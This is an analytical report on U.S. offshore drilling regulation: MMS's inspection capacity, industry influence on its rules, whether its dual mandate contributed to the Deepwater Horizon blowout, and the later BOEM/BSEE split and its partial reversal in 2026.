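MMS inspected every offshore facility in the Gulf at least once a year, and each rig about once a month while it was drilling. According to figures from the House committee, the number of inspectors hardly changed as the industry moved into deep water.

| | 1985 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet | 65 | 602 |
| Share of offshore oil production from those depths | 6% | 80% |
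| Share of offshore gas production from those depths | under 1% | 45% |
| MMS inspectors in the Gulf | 55 | about 60 |

The committee counted almost 4,000 facilities for those 60 inspectors, while the U.S. Department of the Interior counted about 3,000 facilities and 55 inspectors. Depending on the count, each inspector had 54 to 67 facilities to cover. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities.

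In 2007, consultants told MMS that its staffing for minerals management had fallen by 36 percent since 1983, while oil production had risen by 185 percent since 1982. The cuts had not affected inspectors, but each inspector had to check more complex equipment and fly farther. In February 2010, the department asked Congress for $900,000 to hire six more inspectors.

MMS had no formal training course, exam or certificate for inspectors. New recruits learned from colleagues, and how long this lasted varied by office. The Bureau of Land Management, in the same department, trained its oil and gas inspectors in a program that lasted more than a year and ended with an exam. Without such a program, MMS tended to hire people who already knew the work, usually from the oil industry. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey thought their training was insufficient, and some said they relied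 on company representatives to explain the technology on a platform.

William Reilly, a co-chairman of the National Commission, said at a hearing in December 2010 that regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) also reports that the commission's staff criticized the inspectors' cozy relationship with the industry.

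Companies usually knew when an inspector was coming. Under Coast Guard security rules, inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice before visiting some facilities. For the others, MMS asked inspectors in 2005 to give five minutes' warning, but in 2007 it told them to call 20 minutes ahead and again 5 minutes ahead. Several inspectors reported that crews stopped work in certain areas while they were on board. Nine in ten of those surveyed saw a critical need for more surprise visits. The campaign group Oil Change International, relying on press reports, says in *Offshore Safety Inspections Were Compromised* that the last inspection of the Deepwater Horizon took place about three weeks before the explosion and lasted two hours.

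In 2009 inspectors made 41 percent of their visits alone. Most of the inspectors the department interviewed said that companies pressed them to report fewer violations. Workers on a platform might say "there goes my bonus", or a manager might phone the inspector's office to complain. One new inspector cited several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company called to complain about his behavior before he got back to his desk. Companies could also ask the district manager to withdraw a citation, and an inspector who disagreed with the decision had no effective way to appeal it.

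Inspectors and other staff gave these accounts in the summer of 2010, after the disaster, when they had reason to stress how little support they had received. But their complaints were specific, and some match MMS's directives and records. Reviewers also found the employees they met to be dedicated professionals.

MMS could fine a company at most $35,000 per violation per day, a small amount for the many operators that spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility. Inspectors issued 2,298 citations in 2009, and MMS referred only 87 of them for a possible fine. The penalty process could take almost a year, or longer if the company appealed. Inspectors could take stronger action by ordering a company to shut down faulty equipment or a whole facility immediately. Production would then stop until MMS agreed that the company had fixed the problem.

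Environmental enforcement was even weaker. MMS never had a unit for environmental compliance and enforcement, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*.

### Safety rules and industry standards

MMS also wrote the rules that its inspectors enforced. It often adopted standards the industry had developed, or set a general aim and let companies decide how to meet it. The argument for this approach is sound, since companies understand their equipment better than a small agency does and detailed rules can soon become outdated. But it works only if the agency checks whether companies have met the aim, which MMS did not always do.

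One example is the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves that sits on top of a well at the seabed. Its last safeguard is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. In July 2001 the Norwegian research organization SINTEF advised that every preventer used in deepwater drilling should have two of these rams. In December 2002 the consulting firm West Engineering Services gave MMS a "grim picture" of the chance that a ram would work in an emergency.

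MMS could have required a second ram when it issued a broad new drilling rule in February 2003, but it only required each company to show in its permit application that its ram could cut the pipe it was using. In May 2010 Frank Patton, the drilling engineer for the New Orleans district, testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information in applications. West Engineering had warned in September 2004 that operators of at least some rigs had not considered critical questions about whether their rams would cut the pipe. The House committee's staff wrote that the department "never acted on these warnings". That overlooks the 2003 rule, though the rule's requirement was of little use when the reviewing engineer did not check for compliance.

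MMS took a similar approach to the preventer's backup controls, which are meant to close the well if the rig loses contact with the preventer or the main controls fail. In 2000 MMS told companies that they needed a backup system but let them decide what kind. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2010 complained that this had put oil companies "on the honor system". West Engineering examined backup systems in March 2003 and recommended that remotely operated underwater vehicles be able to deliver more than enough pressure to cut the pipe. MMS did not change its rules. In June 2009 it reminded companies that it considered a backup "an essential component" of a deepwater drilling system, and the next year the backup systems on the Deepwater Horizon failed.

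The industry's influence on a rule is easier to see in the case of cementing. Drillers pump cement into the gap between the steel casing and the surrounding rock to stop oil and gas from rising through it. In June 2000 MMS observed that its rules did not cover cementing methods. Because pressure had built up in the casing of many wells, it questioned whether leaving the methods to each company's judgment had worked, and it asked for comments. The Offshore Operators Committee, which represented 70 companies, replied that it would support guidance but oppose detailed requirements. MMS left such requirements out of the 2003 rule and joined an American Petroleum Institute committee that was writing industry guidelines. It said it would consider further regulation once the committee had finished.

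At Macondo, BP used only six centralizers, devices that center the casing in the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. It also decided not to run a cement bond log, a test of how well the cement has stuck. The House committee's investigators thought both choices may have made a blowout more likely.

MMS sometimes identified a problem itself and then left it unsolved. In 2000, its Gulf office told companies that the models used to predict the path of an oil spill were "not adequate" for deep water, and said it would require a better one. MMS's 2004 analysis still covered only surface spills, and in 2006 the agency told companies to keep using that analysis.

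The longest delay concerned safety management systems, which require a company to look for the hazards in its own operations and show how it controls them, in addition to passing an inspector's checklist. According to the National Commission, MMS first proposed the idea in 1991. For most of the next two decades, it encouraged companies to adopt these systems voluntarily.

In June 2009 MMS finally proposed to make parts of a safety management system compulsory. Companies would have to analyze the hazards at each facility, assess the risks of significant changes to equipment, procedures or staff, and keep their operating and maintenance procedures up to date. That September the Offshore Operators Committee and the American Petroleum Institute objected, arguing that voluntary programs flexible enough to suit each company's culture would best achieve the same goals. MMS had not finished the rule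 when the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

The industry had gone a long time without a disaster on this scale, and officials shared its confidence. Mary Kendall, the department's acting Inspector General, and her fellow reviewers wrote that the accident had challenged forty years of "generally accepted belief" that companies could drill safely under the existing rules. But from 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to a National Commission finding cited by the legal scholar Weaver. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation.

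### The Inspector General's reports

By 2010 MMS was best known to the public for a scandal in its revenue program. Under royalty-in-kind, companies could pay the government its share in oil or gas instead of cash, and MMS staff then sold the fuel on the open market. This work brought the office in Lakewood, Colorado, into close contact with oil companies. In September 2008 the department's Inspector General, Earl Devaney, reported that between January 2002 and July 2006 about a third of the program's staff had socialized with and accepted gifts from employees of companies they did official business with. He also found illegal drug use and sexual relationships between MMS staff and company employees. Time's *Washington's Revolving Door* quotes him describing a "culture of ethical failure".

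These employees sold oil and did not approve wells or inspect rigs, so the report is evidence about the agency's ethics and management but contains little about how the agency oversaw drilling.

A second report, dated March 31, 2010, did concern the safety side. It covered the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where MMS inspectors were based. Kendall, by then acting Inspector General, found that a "culture of accepting gifts from oil and gas companies" had been prevalent there before 2007. The gifts appeared to decline sharply after MMS fired a regional supervisor in January 2007 for accepting them. She also found that in the summer of 2008 one inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

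Personal ties to the industry were hard to avoid on the Gulf coast. Many inspectors had worked for oil companies and had relatives who still did. One inspector arrived at a platform and found that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer for the visit. He refused to do the inspection with his brother present, and the company sent someone else to accompany him.

Salazar began ethics reforms soon after he became Secretary in January 2009. He issued a new code of conduct for MMS, and that September he announced the end of the royalty-in-kind program. The House committee's staff concluded that these changes had little effect on how the agency handled permits. MMS approved BP's exploration plan, its drilling permit and the late change to its casing while Salazar was in office.

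## Did the dual mandate contribute to the Deepwater Horizon disaster?

Investigators largely agree on what went wrong at the Macondo well. In April 2010 BP was preparing to close the well temporarily so that the rig could leave and BP could return later to produce oil. The cement that BP and its contractor Halliburton had pumped to the bottom failed to seal off the oil and gas. On April 20 the rig's crew, who worked for the drilling company Transocean, tested the well for leaks. The result clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread it. The crew then missed further warning signs in the last hour before the blowout. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced all these failures to poor management by the three companies.

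People disagree about why MMS did not prevent those mistakes. Its dual mandate may have weakened its safety rules over two decades, but there is little evidence that any official approved anything at Macondo for the sake of revenue or production.

### The case against the dual mandate

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up of MMS on May 19, 2010, a month after the explosion. He said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". President Obama said the government would separate the people who permit drilling from those who make sure it is safe. The National Commission also criticized the agency's incentive to promote drilling. It added that revenue growth had come to depend on deepwater wells, which were more dangerous, and that oversight had not improved to match.

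Flournoy and colleagues called the spill "entirely preventable". In a press release from the Center for Progressive Reform (2010), which published their paper, Flournoy said that BP was responsible "without question" but also faulted MMS's permissive approach. According to the Center's *New CPR Study Chronicles Series of Regulatory Failures*, the spill would not have happened if determined leaders had backed the regulators and given them enough resources. This strong claim is as much about leadership and money as about the agency's structure.

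All these critics point out that MMS gained from drilling and that its oversight was weak. To show that the first caused the second, they would need evidence that the people responsible for safety acted on the agency's interest in drilling. In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) observed that most commentators had asked why the industry captured MMS, and paid less attention to how far it had done so and whether that explained the spill. In his dissertation, he looks for evidence of a causal link in the agency's history, and treats the conflict between revenue and safety separately from the conflict between leasing and safety.

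### Revenue against safety

The people who collected revenue had little contact with the people who oversaw drilling. In September 2008, according to Carrigan, 56 percent of MMS's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4 percent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 5 percent worked in Colorado and 69 percent in Louisiana. The two divisions' computer systems were only partly linked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that year that the offshore division did not pass on companies' corrections to their production figures to the royalty staff. If the offshore division had put revenue first, it would probably have taken more care to share the figures needed to collect it.

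Carrigan also argues that if MMS had neglected safety for revenue, it should have been good at collecting revenue. Congress's complaints suggest that it was not. From 1986 through 2009, GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue work and seven mainly about its offshore division.

This second argument is weaker. Auditors tend to look where Congress is interested, and a missing royalty payment is easier to find than a missing safety rule. The lack of criticism might mean that the offshore division was doing well or that nobody was checking. The multitask model would also predict the lack of criticism, since overseers respond more easily to what they can measure.

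Carrigan's budget figures are harder to interpret. From 1983 to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell 38 percent after inflation. Its staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue division's grew from 466 to 691. In a regression covering 1983 to 2009, each extra dollar for the revenue division was associated with about $2.10 less for the offshore division. That fell to about 65 cents after 1997, when Congress let MMS fund its offshore work with some rental fees. Carrigan concludes that the two divisions were competing for money, which does not fit the idea that they worked together to maximize revenue.

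The regression cannot show that one division's gain caused the other's loss, because it has only 27 yearly observations of budgets that drifted up or down for many reasons, and giving one office a dollar cannot by itself take two dollars from another. But if the divisions did compete for money, that was also a drawback of combining the tasks. In years when a House oversight committee questioned MMS about revenue, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9.4 million a year more than the offshore division's. In other years there was almost no difference. Congress may have been fixing royalty collection with money that could have paid for engineers, although two separate bureaus in the same department could have competed in the same way.

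A larger gap in Carrigan's argument is that his staff figures concern the people who collected and audited payments, but much of the money came from lease auctions, which the offshore division ran. Chris Oynes, who directed the agency's Gulf office, won a presidential award in 1998 for leasing a record number of tracts, which brought in $824 million. *Why Agencies Fail*, a pair of blog posts hosted by Middlebury College, draws on a newspaper interview in which he said that headquarters, under both parties, cared more about leasing than about the difficulty of getting the oil out. The desire for revenue could therefore influence the offshore division without any involvement from the payment staff in Colorado.

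### Leasing against safety

MMS handled both leasing and safety in its offshore division. Most of the division's staff worked along the Gulf coast, and a single environmental study could support both a lease sale and a safety decision. When Salazar's department planned the break-up of MMS, it described leasing and safety as "tightly interconnected" and expected them to be much harder to separate than revenue collection.

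After the spill, current and former MMS scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks. One said that staff were "not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact". The scientists spoke anonymously and complained about harm to the environment, not the design of wells. But their accounts match what critics of the dual mandate would predict, and the scientists worked in the division that oversaw Macondo.

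Carrigan accepts that combining leasing and safety made a conflict possible. He asks why safety lost, when leasing could have lost instead, and finds the answer in politics. His count of the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified shows how lawmakers' interests changed:

| Period | Finding oil and gas | Leasing | Environment | Safety regulation | Revenue | All hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
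| 1982–1993 | 26 | 25 | 38 | 21 | 19 | 67 |
| 1994–1997 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 1998–2009 | 18 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 35 |

Some hearings covered several topics, so the columns add up to more than the total. The table leaves out budget hearings.

In 1995 Congress also suspended royalties on new deepwater leases until they had produced a certain amount of oil or gas. The average depth of the water over the Gulf's producing oil wells increased by less than 4 feet a month in the five years before the law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after. The government was willing to give up royalties to get more drilling, which suggests that development was sometimes a stronger motive than revenue, even though record lease sales followed. In 2006 Congress ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year.

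Public opinion moved the same way. In 1991, Americans who told Gallup they would put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who said the opposite by almost four to one. By early 2010, slightly more people chose growth than the environment.

The record on spills gave officials little reason to resist. Offshore drilling and production spilled almost 380,000 barrels from 1965 through 1970, but only about 10,000 from 1992 through 1997. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Carrigan acknowledges that such a record can hide the risk of a rare disaster. The Macondo well alone released about 13 times as much oil as the industry had spilled from 1965 through 1970. The earlier decline in spills helps explain the complacency, but it is poor evidence that MMS was doing its job well.

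MMS also had an innocent reason to concentrate its inspections on small companies. Between 1985 and 1992 the number of companies producing in the Gulf rose from 64 to 133, and MMS worried that the many small newcomers lacked money and staff. It worked with the large companies to develop deepwater technology that neither side yet understood. A study that MMS commissioned in 1998 found no evidence that small companies had worse spill records. Carrigan thinks a regulator that cared only about the public could have made the same choice. That may be true, but the choice left MMS dependent on companies like BP for its knowledge of the most dangerous wells.

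In a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Carrigan argued that commentators had paid too much attention to the agency's internal conflict and too little to outside pressure. But the National Commission found that the dual mandate made MMS easier to pressure, and the managers who were asked for more oil were also responsible for safety. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same president and Congress, and Carrigan doubts it would have behaved very differently, but its managers would not have had to deliver lease sales.

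The evidence that leasing conflicted with safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that royalty collection did, but it is still mostly circumstantial. It shows that the same people served both leasing and safety goals and that their superiors preferred leasing, but not that anyone changed a safety decision at Macondo to help leasing.

### Money and expertise

Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the National Commission, said regulators had lacked "the capacity and will to demand world class safety standards", according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). A reorganization might strengthen an agency's will, but its capacity depends more on money and skilled people.

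The shortage of capacity is well documented. The New Orleans district office handled 25 to 30 percent of all drilling permits in the Gulf, and its one engineer reviewed several hundred a year. Carrigan's figures imply that the safety program's budget, adjusted for inflation, was about 3 percent lower in 2009 than in 1983, although most offshore oil production had moved into deep water by 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* notes that MMS, whose resources were stretched, halved the frequency of one set of blowout preventer tests.

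More money would not have solved the problem quickly. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who had directed MMS, told the commission that no school taught the knowledge of rigs the job required. She compared the job to that of an auto mechanic, who has to spend time under the hood. The agency therefore had to compete with oil companies for experienced people.

Lack of expertise explains the officials' decisions at Macondo better than a desire for revenue does. A separate safety agency with the same budget would also have lacked expertise. The two explanations overlap only to the extent that MMS's other duties drew money and attention away from safety.

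### The Interior Department's claim about root causes

In July 2026 the Department of the Interior gave a different account when it put leasing and safety back into one agency. It wrote that reviews, which it did not name, had found that the disaster's root causes "primarily involved operational failures by companies and operators", and not organizational deficiencies within MMS.

According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the National Commission's second main conclusion was that identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate causes of the blowout. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, concluded that better management by BP and its contractors would "almost certainly" have prevented the blowout. His team also wrote that putting more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented it.

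The part about MMS is misleading. The commission's third conclusion was that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling. It found that the agency's incentive to promote drilling was in tension with its safety mandate, which is an organizational deficiency. Bartlit's team found that the rules in force "had little relevance to the technical and management problems" behind the blowout, and that MMS staff lacked the training to judge the project's overall safety. His report covered the agency's structure only briefly because other commission staff were responsible for that subject.

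The department could have made a narrower claim. The commission did not show that the structure of MMS caused the blowout, and Carrigan's research gives reasons to doubt that it was a main cause. But even when a company's mistake is the immediate cause of an accident, a weak regulator can make that mistake more likely to go uncorrected.

The department also applied its argument only to leasing and safety, and left revenue collection in a separate office to avoid future conflicts of interest. Yet the evidence from MMS suggests that leasing and safety, which it recombined, had conflicted more than the tasks it kept apart.

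### What would a separate safety agency have done differently?

Whether the dual mandate contributed to the disaster depends on what else would have been different without it. A separate safety agency with the same engineer, workload and rules would probably have made nearly the same decisions. The most important test of this is BP's request of April 16, 2010, four days before the explosion.

To close the well, BP had to set a cement plug inside it. The rules required the top of the plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed, but BP asked to put it 3,000 feet below. Its 40-word justification was mainly that a shallower plug might damage the place where it planned to install a device called a lockdown sleeve. MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible told Bartlit's team that he thought it was beneficial to install the sleeve at that stage, but he had no training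 or expertise in installing one.

Neither the official nor the rules addressed the main danger. Before setting the plug, the crew would replace about 8,300 feet of heavy drilling mud with seawater. The mud's weight helped hold back the oil and gas, and without it the well would depend on the untried cement at the bottom. An agency with specialists and enough time might have asked for a second barrier before the crew removed the mud. If it had just enforced the 1,000-foot limit, the crew could have left about 2,000 feet more mud in place. That would have reduced the danger, but the well might still have blown out. The official's explanation suggests ignorance and haste, and gives no hint that he was considering production or revenue.

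MMS did sometimes refuse BP's requests. On March 10 it turned down one to postpone a scheduled test of the blowout preventer, although BP had a technical reason for the delay. The chief counsel's team also found no evidence that ethical lapses had played a role in the blowout.

In other cases MMS staff saw a risk in the well's design and kept quiet. They said their job was to check whether BP had followed specific rules, not to give it general advice. One feared he might be blamed if he recommended a design that later caused problems. Moving him to a different agency would not have removed that fear unless the new agency also gave him authority to judge the whole design.

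A more diligent agency would have caught some paperwork errors that made no difference to the disaster. Three of BP's applications in mid-April gave the volume of cement for the last section of the well as 26 barrels, when BP planned to use 60. MMS approved all three, which suggests that it did not read them carefully.

The blowout preventer is a more serious case. MMS rules required companies to have the device taken apart and inspected every three to five years, but the makers had last certified major parts of the one at Macondo in December 2000. An MMS inspector visited on April 1, 2010 and did not mention this, perhaps because it was not on the inspectors' checklist. A better checklist might have forced BP and Transocean to overhaul the device. An overhaul probably would not have saved the eleven workers, because gas was already above the preventer by the time the crew activated it. At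 best, a working preventer might have reduced the spill.

Different rules for testing the well could have mattered more. MMS did not require a negative pressure test, which checks for leaks by lowering the pressure in a well to see whether anything flows in. BP ran one anyway, but the supervisors misread it. They had no clear criteria for deciding whether the well had passed, and they accepted an implausible explanation for the abnormal pressure. After the disaster, the government required companies to submit their test procedures and criteria in advance. An earlier rule like this would have given the crew a standard to compare the result with, though they would still have had to apply it correctly.

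MMS rules also did not require companies to report laboratory tests of their cement. Some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the mixture for Macondo was unstable. BP had one of the failed results and did not examine it properly. A regulator that demanded the results and had someone qualified to read them could have stopped the job before the crew pumped the cement.

It is hard to know whether a separate agency would have written these rules, since hardly anyone seems to have been asking for them. But MMS had already proposed the long-delayed rule on safety management systems, which would have covered significant changes to procedures. BP required a formal risk review when its engineers changed a well's approved design, but not when they changed a procedure such as the one for closing the well. They revised that procedure repeatedly in the final days before the disaster and never formally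 analyzed the risks.

The National Commission, as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that "industry or skeptical agency appointees" had repeatedly blocked this reform. A separate safety agency would have faced the same companies, and the same presidents would have chosen its leaders. But those leaders would have had less reason to worry about slowing production, and finishing the rule would have been one of their main jobs, so they might well have finished it before 2010. BP could still have treated the risk review as paperwork, as it had treated other warnings, but someone would have had to write down what might happen when the mud was removed.

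## What did splitting the offshore regulator change, and why was it partly reversed in 2026?

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on May 19, 2010, while oil was still flowing from the Macondo well. His Order 3299 called for three bodies with separate missions, which the department took more than sixteen months to set up. In June 2010 it renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which still handled both leasing and safety. That October, revenue collection moved to ONRR, under the Assistant Secretary for Policy, Management and Budget. On October 1, 2011, the department split BOEMRE into BOEM, for leasing, and BSEE, for safety (Interior Department, 2011). These two bureaus still reported to a single assistant secretary.

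Michael Bromwich ran BOEMRE during the transition and became BSEE's first director. He told Congress in July 2011 that the split would give engineers and inspectors "greater independence, more budgetary autonomy, and clearer mission focus".

Congress never wrote the new structure into law. *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* (Hagerty, 2012) describes two bills that would have done so. A House committee approved one in November 2011 and a Senate committee held hearings on the other, but both then stalled. The National Commission had wanted a stronger safety body, with a director whose fixed term could outlast a change of president. BSEE's director had no fixed term, and a later Secretary could abolish the bureau by signing another order.

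### Where the department drew the line

| Task | Until 2010 | October 2011 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting royalties | MMS | ONRR | ONRR |
| Selling leases | MMS | BOEM | MMA |
| Environmental review and exploration plans | MMS | BOEM | MMA |
| Drilling permits | MMS | BSEE | MMA |
| Safety rules, inspections and fines | MMS | BSEE | MMA |
| Disqualifying an unfit operator | MMS | BOEM, after a referral from BSEE | MMA |

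The split left some safety decisions with BOEM, the bureau that promoted drilling. Bromwich described BOEM as responsible for "promoting and managing" offshore development, but it also reviewed exploration plans and their environmental effects. After the split, BOEM would have handled BP's exploration plan for Macondo, which MMS had exempted from detailed review, and BSEE would have handled only the drilling permit and the late changes to the well. The department tried to protect the environmental work by giving BOEM a chief environmental officer.

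BSEE could fine a company or shut down a platform. But if it concluded that a company was unfit to operate at all, it had to refer the case to BOEM, which decided whether to disqualify the company. This gave BOEM control over one of the most severe penalties for bad drilling, even though it also wanted the leases drilled.

BSEE also had a small production duty. Its mission included conserving resources, which in the oil industry means wasting as little as possible of what is in the ground. *Differing views on BSEE performance* (Bailey, 2017) lists "maximizing resource recovery" as part of the bureau's work. This is a much weaker form of promotion than selling leases, because a company that wastes gas or damages a reservoir may also be unsafe.

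### New rules and more money

The two most important safety rules after the disaster came out in the fall of 2010, a year before BSEE existed. The Drilling Safety Rule set standards for well design, casing, cementing and blowout preventers, and required a professional engineer to certify each drilling program. The Workplace Safety Rule made safety management systems compulsory, nearly twenty years after MMS first proposed the idea. BOEMRE also began requiring companies to provide a blowout scenario and a worst-case estimate for each well, and to prove that they could quickly get equipment to contain a deepwater blowout.

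An agency that still sold leases therefore adopted in a few months what MMS had put off for two decades. The most likely explanation is that the president, Congress and the public suddenly put safety first. The multitask model predicts the same response from a combined agency when its overseers raise the reward for safety work. ONRR's departure that October can hardly explain the change, since the royalty staff had little to do with drilling rules.

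Other reforms began under BOEMRE. It barred inspectors from inspecting a former employer's facilities. Between September 2010 and April 2011, inspectors in the Gulf stepped aside from assignments more than 50 times because of a possible conflict of interest. BOEMRE also opened a training center and wrote the agency's first formal curriculum for inspectors. After a recruitment drive brought in more than 500 applications in two weeks, it planned to send inspectors out in teams.

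BSEE revised its own biggest rule, the well control rule of 2016, under each of the next two presidents. The original version required two shear rams on blowout preventers at the seabed, which was close to what the Norwegian researchers at SINTEF had advised in 2001. It also required outside organizations approved by BSEE to check the equipment. In 2019, under President Trump, BSEE relaxed parts of the rule and gave up its power to approve those organizations, although companies still had to hire independent ones. In 2023, under President Biden, it tightened some parts again, requiring companies to report equipment failures directly to BSEE and start investigating them within 90 days instead of 120.

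New funding came more slowly than new rules. In 2011 the department asked for another $55 million from the inspection fees companies pay, but the House Appropriations Committee left the increase out of its bill. The maximum fine was by then $40,000 a day, and it was still that amount in 2016, although Bromwich had called it "patently inadequate" when drilling could cost more than a million dollars a day.

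Congress increased BSEE's funding in later years but, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), never adopted a proposal to pay for the regulators out of royalties and industry fees. In 2017 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies on management, warned that BSEE faced budget problems because inspection fees were too low and other collections were falling. A regulator that depends partly on industry fees can lose money when the industry shrinks, even if the remaining equipment is old and needs more attention.

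### How well did BSEE do its job?

BSEE had one main mission but still was not a well-run agency. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that, more than four years after opening, BSEE was still investigating accidents under guidance that MMS and the department had written between 2003 and 2010. Reviewers had warned after the disaster that this guidance gave too little detail on how to plan an investigation or document evidence.

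Under one of these old policies, an Accident Investigation Board was responsible for spotting trends. BSEE officials told GAO that the board had produced no reports and had stopped work after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Nobody had reassigned its job. Managers had thought that collecting and filing accident reports was enough, so BSEE could not tell whether the same kind of accident kept happening.

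BSEE's special investigations unit tracked its cases in a spreadsheet, listing each as open or closed, and kept the evidence in paper files. The bureau had signed a contract worth about $560,000 for a proper case system in July 2014 but was not using it. The unit had taken part in five major investigations since August 2013, and all five had overrun their eight-month target.

BSEE also had not finished reforming its enforcement. It had no written criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and its other penalties. In February 2012 it had announced a regulation to strengthen its enforcement powers, but it shelved the regulation in May 2013. It had hired a consultant in April 2013 to develop new enforcement tools, but it did not adopt them.

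Most of these failures have no obvious connection to promotion. GAO's account points to ordinary problems such as unclear roles and disputes between headquarters and the regional offices. Reorganizing may have made these problems worse. BSEE began restructuring again in October 2013, two years after it opened, and put off some decisions until the restructuring was finished.

One of GAO's findings does bear on the dual mandate. After the disaster, investigators suspected that MMS had favored oil development over the environment. To guard against this conflict of goals, BSEE in 2011 had its environmental field staff report to a division chief at headquarters instead of to regional managers. Less than four years later, in February 2015, it put them back under the regional directors without studying the risk. GAO found no explanation for the change in BSEE's planning documents.

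A follow-up review, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017), blamed weak commitment from BSEE's leaders for several stalled projects. BSEE began developing inspections aimed at the riskiest production facilities in 2012, but halted the trial in 2016 because the method for assessing risk was not useful enough and the instructions to inspectors were unclear. Regional staff with years of experience in such inspections could have pointed out these flaws earlier, but headquarters had not made good use of their advice. BSEE had also tried three times since 2014 to develop measures of its own performance, but had put none into use.

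The National Academy of Public Administration published a much more favorable assessment the same month. According to Bailey, it praised BSEE's inspections, permitting and recruitment, and recommended keeping the bureau independent. GAO questioned the study's value. BSEE had commissioned it, and the academy was instructed to cooperate with BSEE's leaders, concentrate on headquarters and rely on documents more than staff interviews. A study done that way could show that BSEE had written good plans but would be less likely to reveal that inspectors were ignoring them.

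BSEE eventually acted on GAO's criticisms. It issued most of the missing policies and procedures in 2017 and 2018, and GAO has since closed all nine of its 2016 recommendations as implemented. In 2021 GAO removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its High-Risk List of government programs that are vulnerable to waste or need reform. Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), a notice from an industry group, credits the removal to a program of more than 180 actions at BSEE.

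However, GAO was judging BSEE's management, and a bureau with good procedures can still miss hazards. In April 2021, GAO criticized BSEE for failing to monitor oil and gas pipelines on the Gulf seabed adequately, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *GAO Finds Offshore Pipeline Oversight Lacking* (2021). The department's management of oil and gas as a whole, onshore and offshore, was still on GAO's High-Risk List in 2025.

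### Has drilling become safer?

A National Academies committee tried to answer this question in 2023. It divided the risk of a catastrophe into 15 elements and graded how well industry and regulators managed each one, on a scale from 1 to 5, at the time of Macondo and at the time of the study. It concluded that most of the industry had improved considerably and was approaching the middle of the scale.

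These grades are the informed opinions of experts. The committee wanted to quantify the change in risk but could not, because nobody had collected consistent data for long enough. Companies reported generally low levels of fires and oil or gas leaks to BSEE, with large swings from year to year and no discernible trend.

Raw accident numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because the industry has changed. In 2010 the government counted between 3,000 and 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. By December 2025 it was overseeing nearly 1,300 offshore structures in all federal waters. The definitions may differ, but the decline is large. Offshore oil production, however, reached record levels in 2018 and 2019, so an unchanged number of fires would have meant more fires per structure but fewer per barrel. Production has also shifted toward deep water, which now accounts for about 95 percent of offshore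 production, compared with 80 percent of oil production before the disaster.

There has been no second Deepwater Horizon, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose a disaster of that size happens on average once in forty years. The chance of getting through BSEE's nearly fifteen years without one would be about 69 percent if drilling had become no safer and 83 percent if the risk had been halved. These chances are so close that a clean record is little help in judging whether the risk fell.

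Smaller accidents continued. In November 2012 an explosion on a production platform in the Gulf killed three workers, and BSEE cited the four companies involved for 40 violations. The next month the Kulluk, a drilling rig under tow, broke loose in heavy seas and ran aground in Alaska.

Even if the experts are right that safety has improved, it is hard to say how much separation contributed. The National Academies listed BSEE's "singular focus on safety" among the main improvements since Macondo, along with safety management systems, the well control rules, better training, data sharing and companies formed to cap deepwater wells. The committee judged that these changes had together reduced risk, but did not estimate each one's contribution. Several came from the industry, which invested billions of dollars in capping equipment and updated more than 250 of its standards. A combined agency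 could have issued the government's rules, as one did in 2010.

Some important gaps had little to do with how duties were divided between bureaus. Contractors carry out at least 80 percent of the work offshore, but BSEE's authority extended only to leaseholders, so it could not directly require a drilling contractor like Transocean to follow the safety management rules. The committee also thought that BSEE's role in policing violations made companies wary of sharing information about near misses. A regulator responsible only for safety still has to choose between punishing companies and encouraging them to report problems openly.

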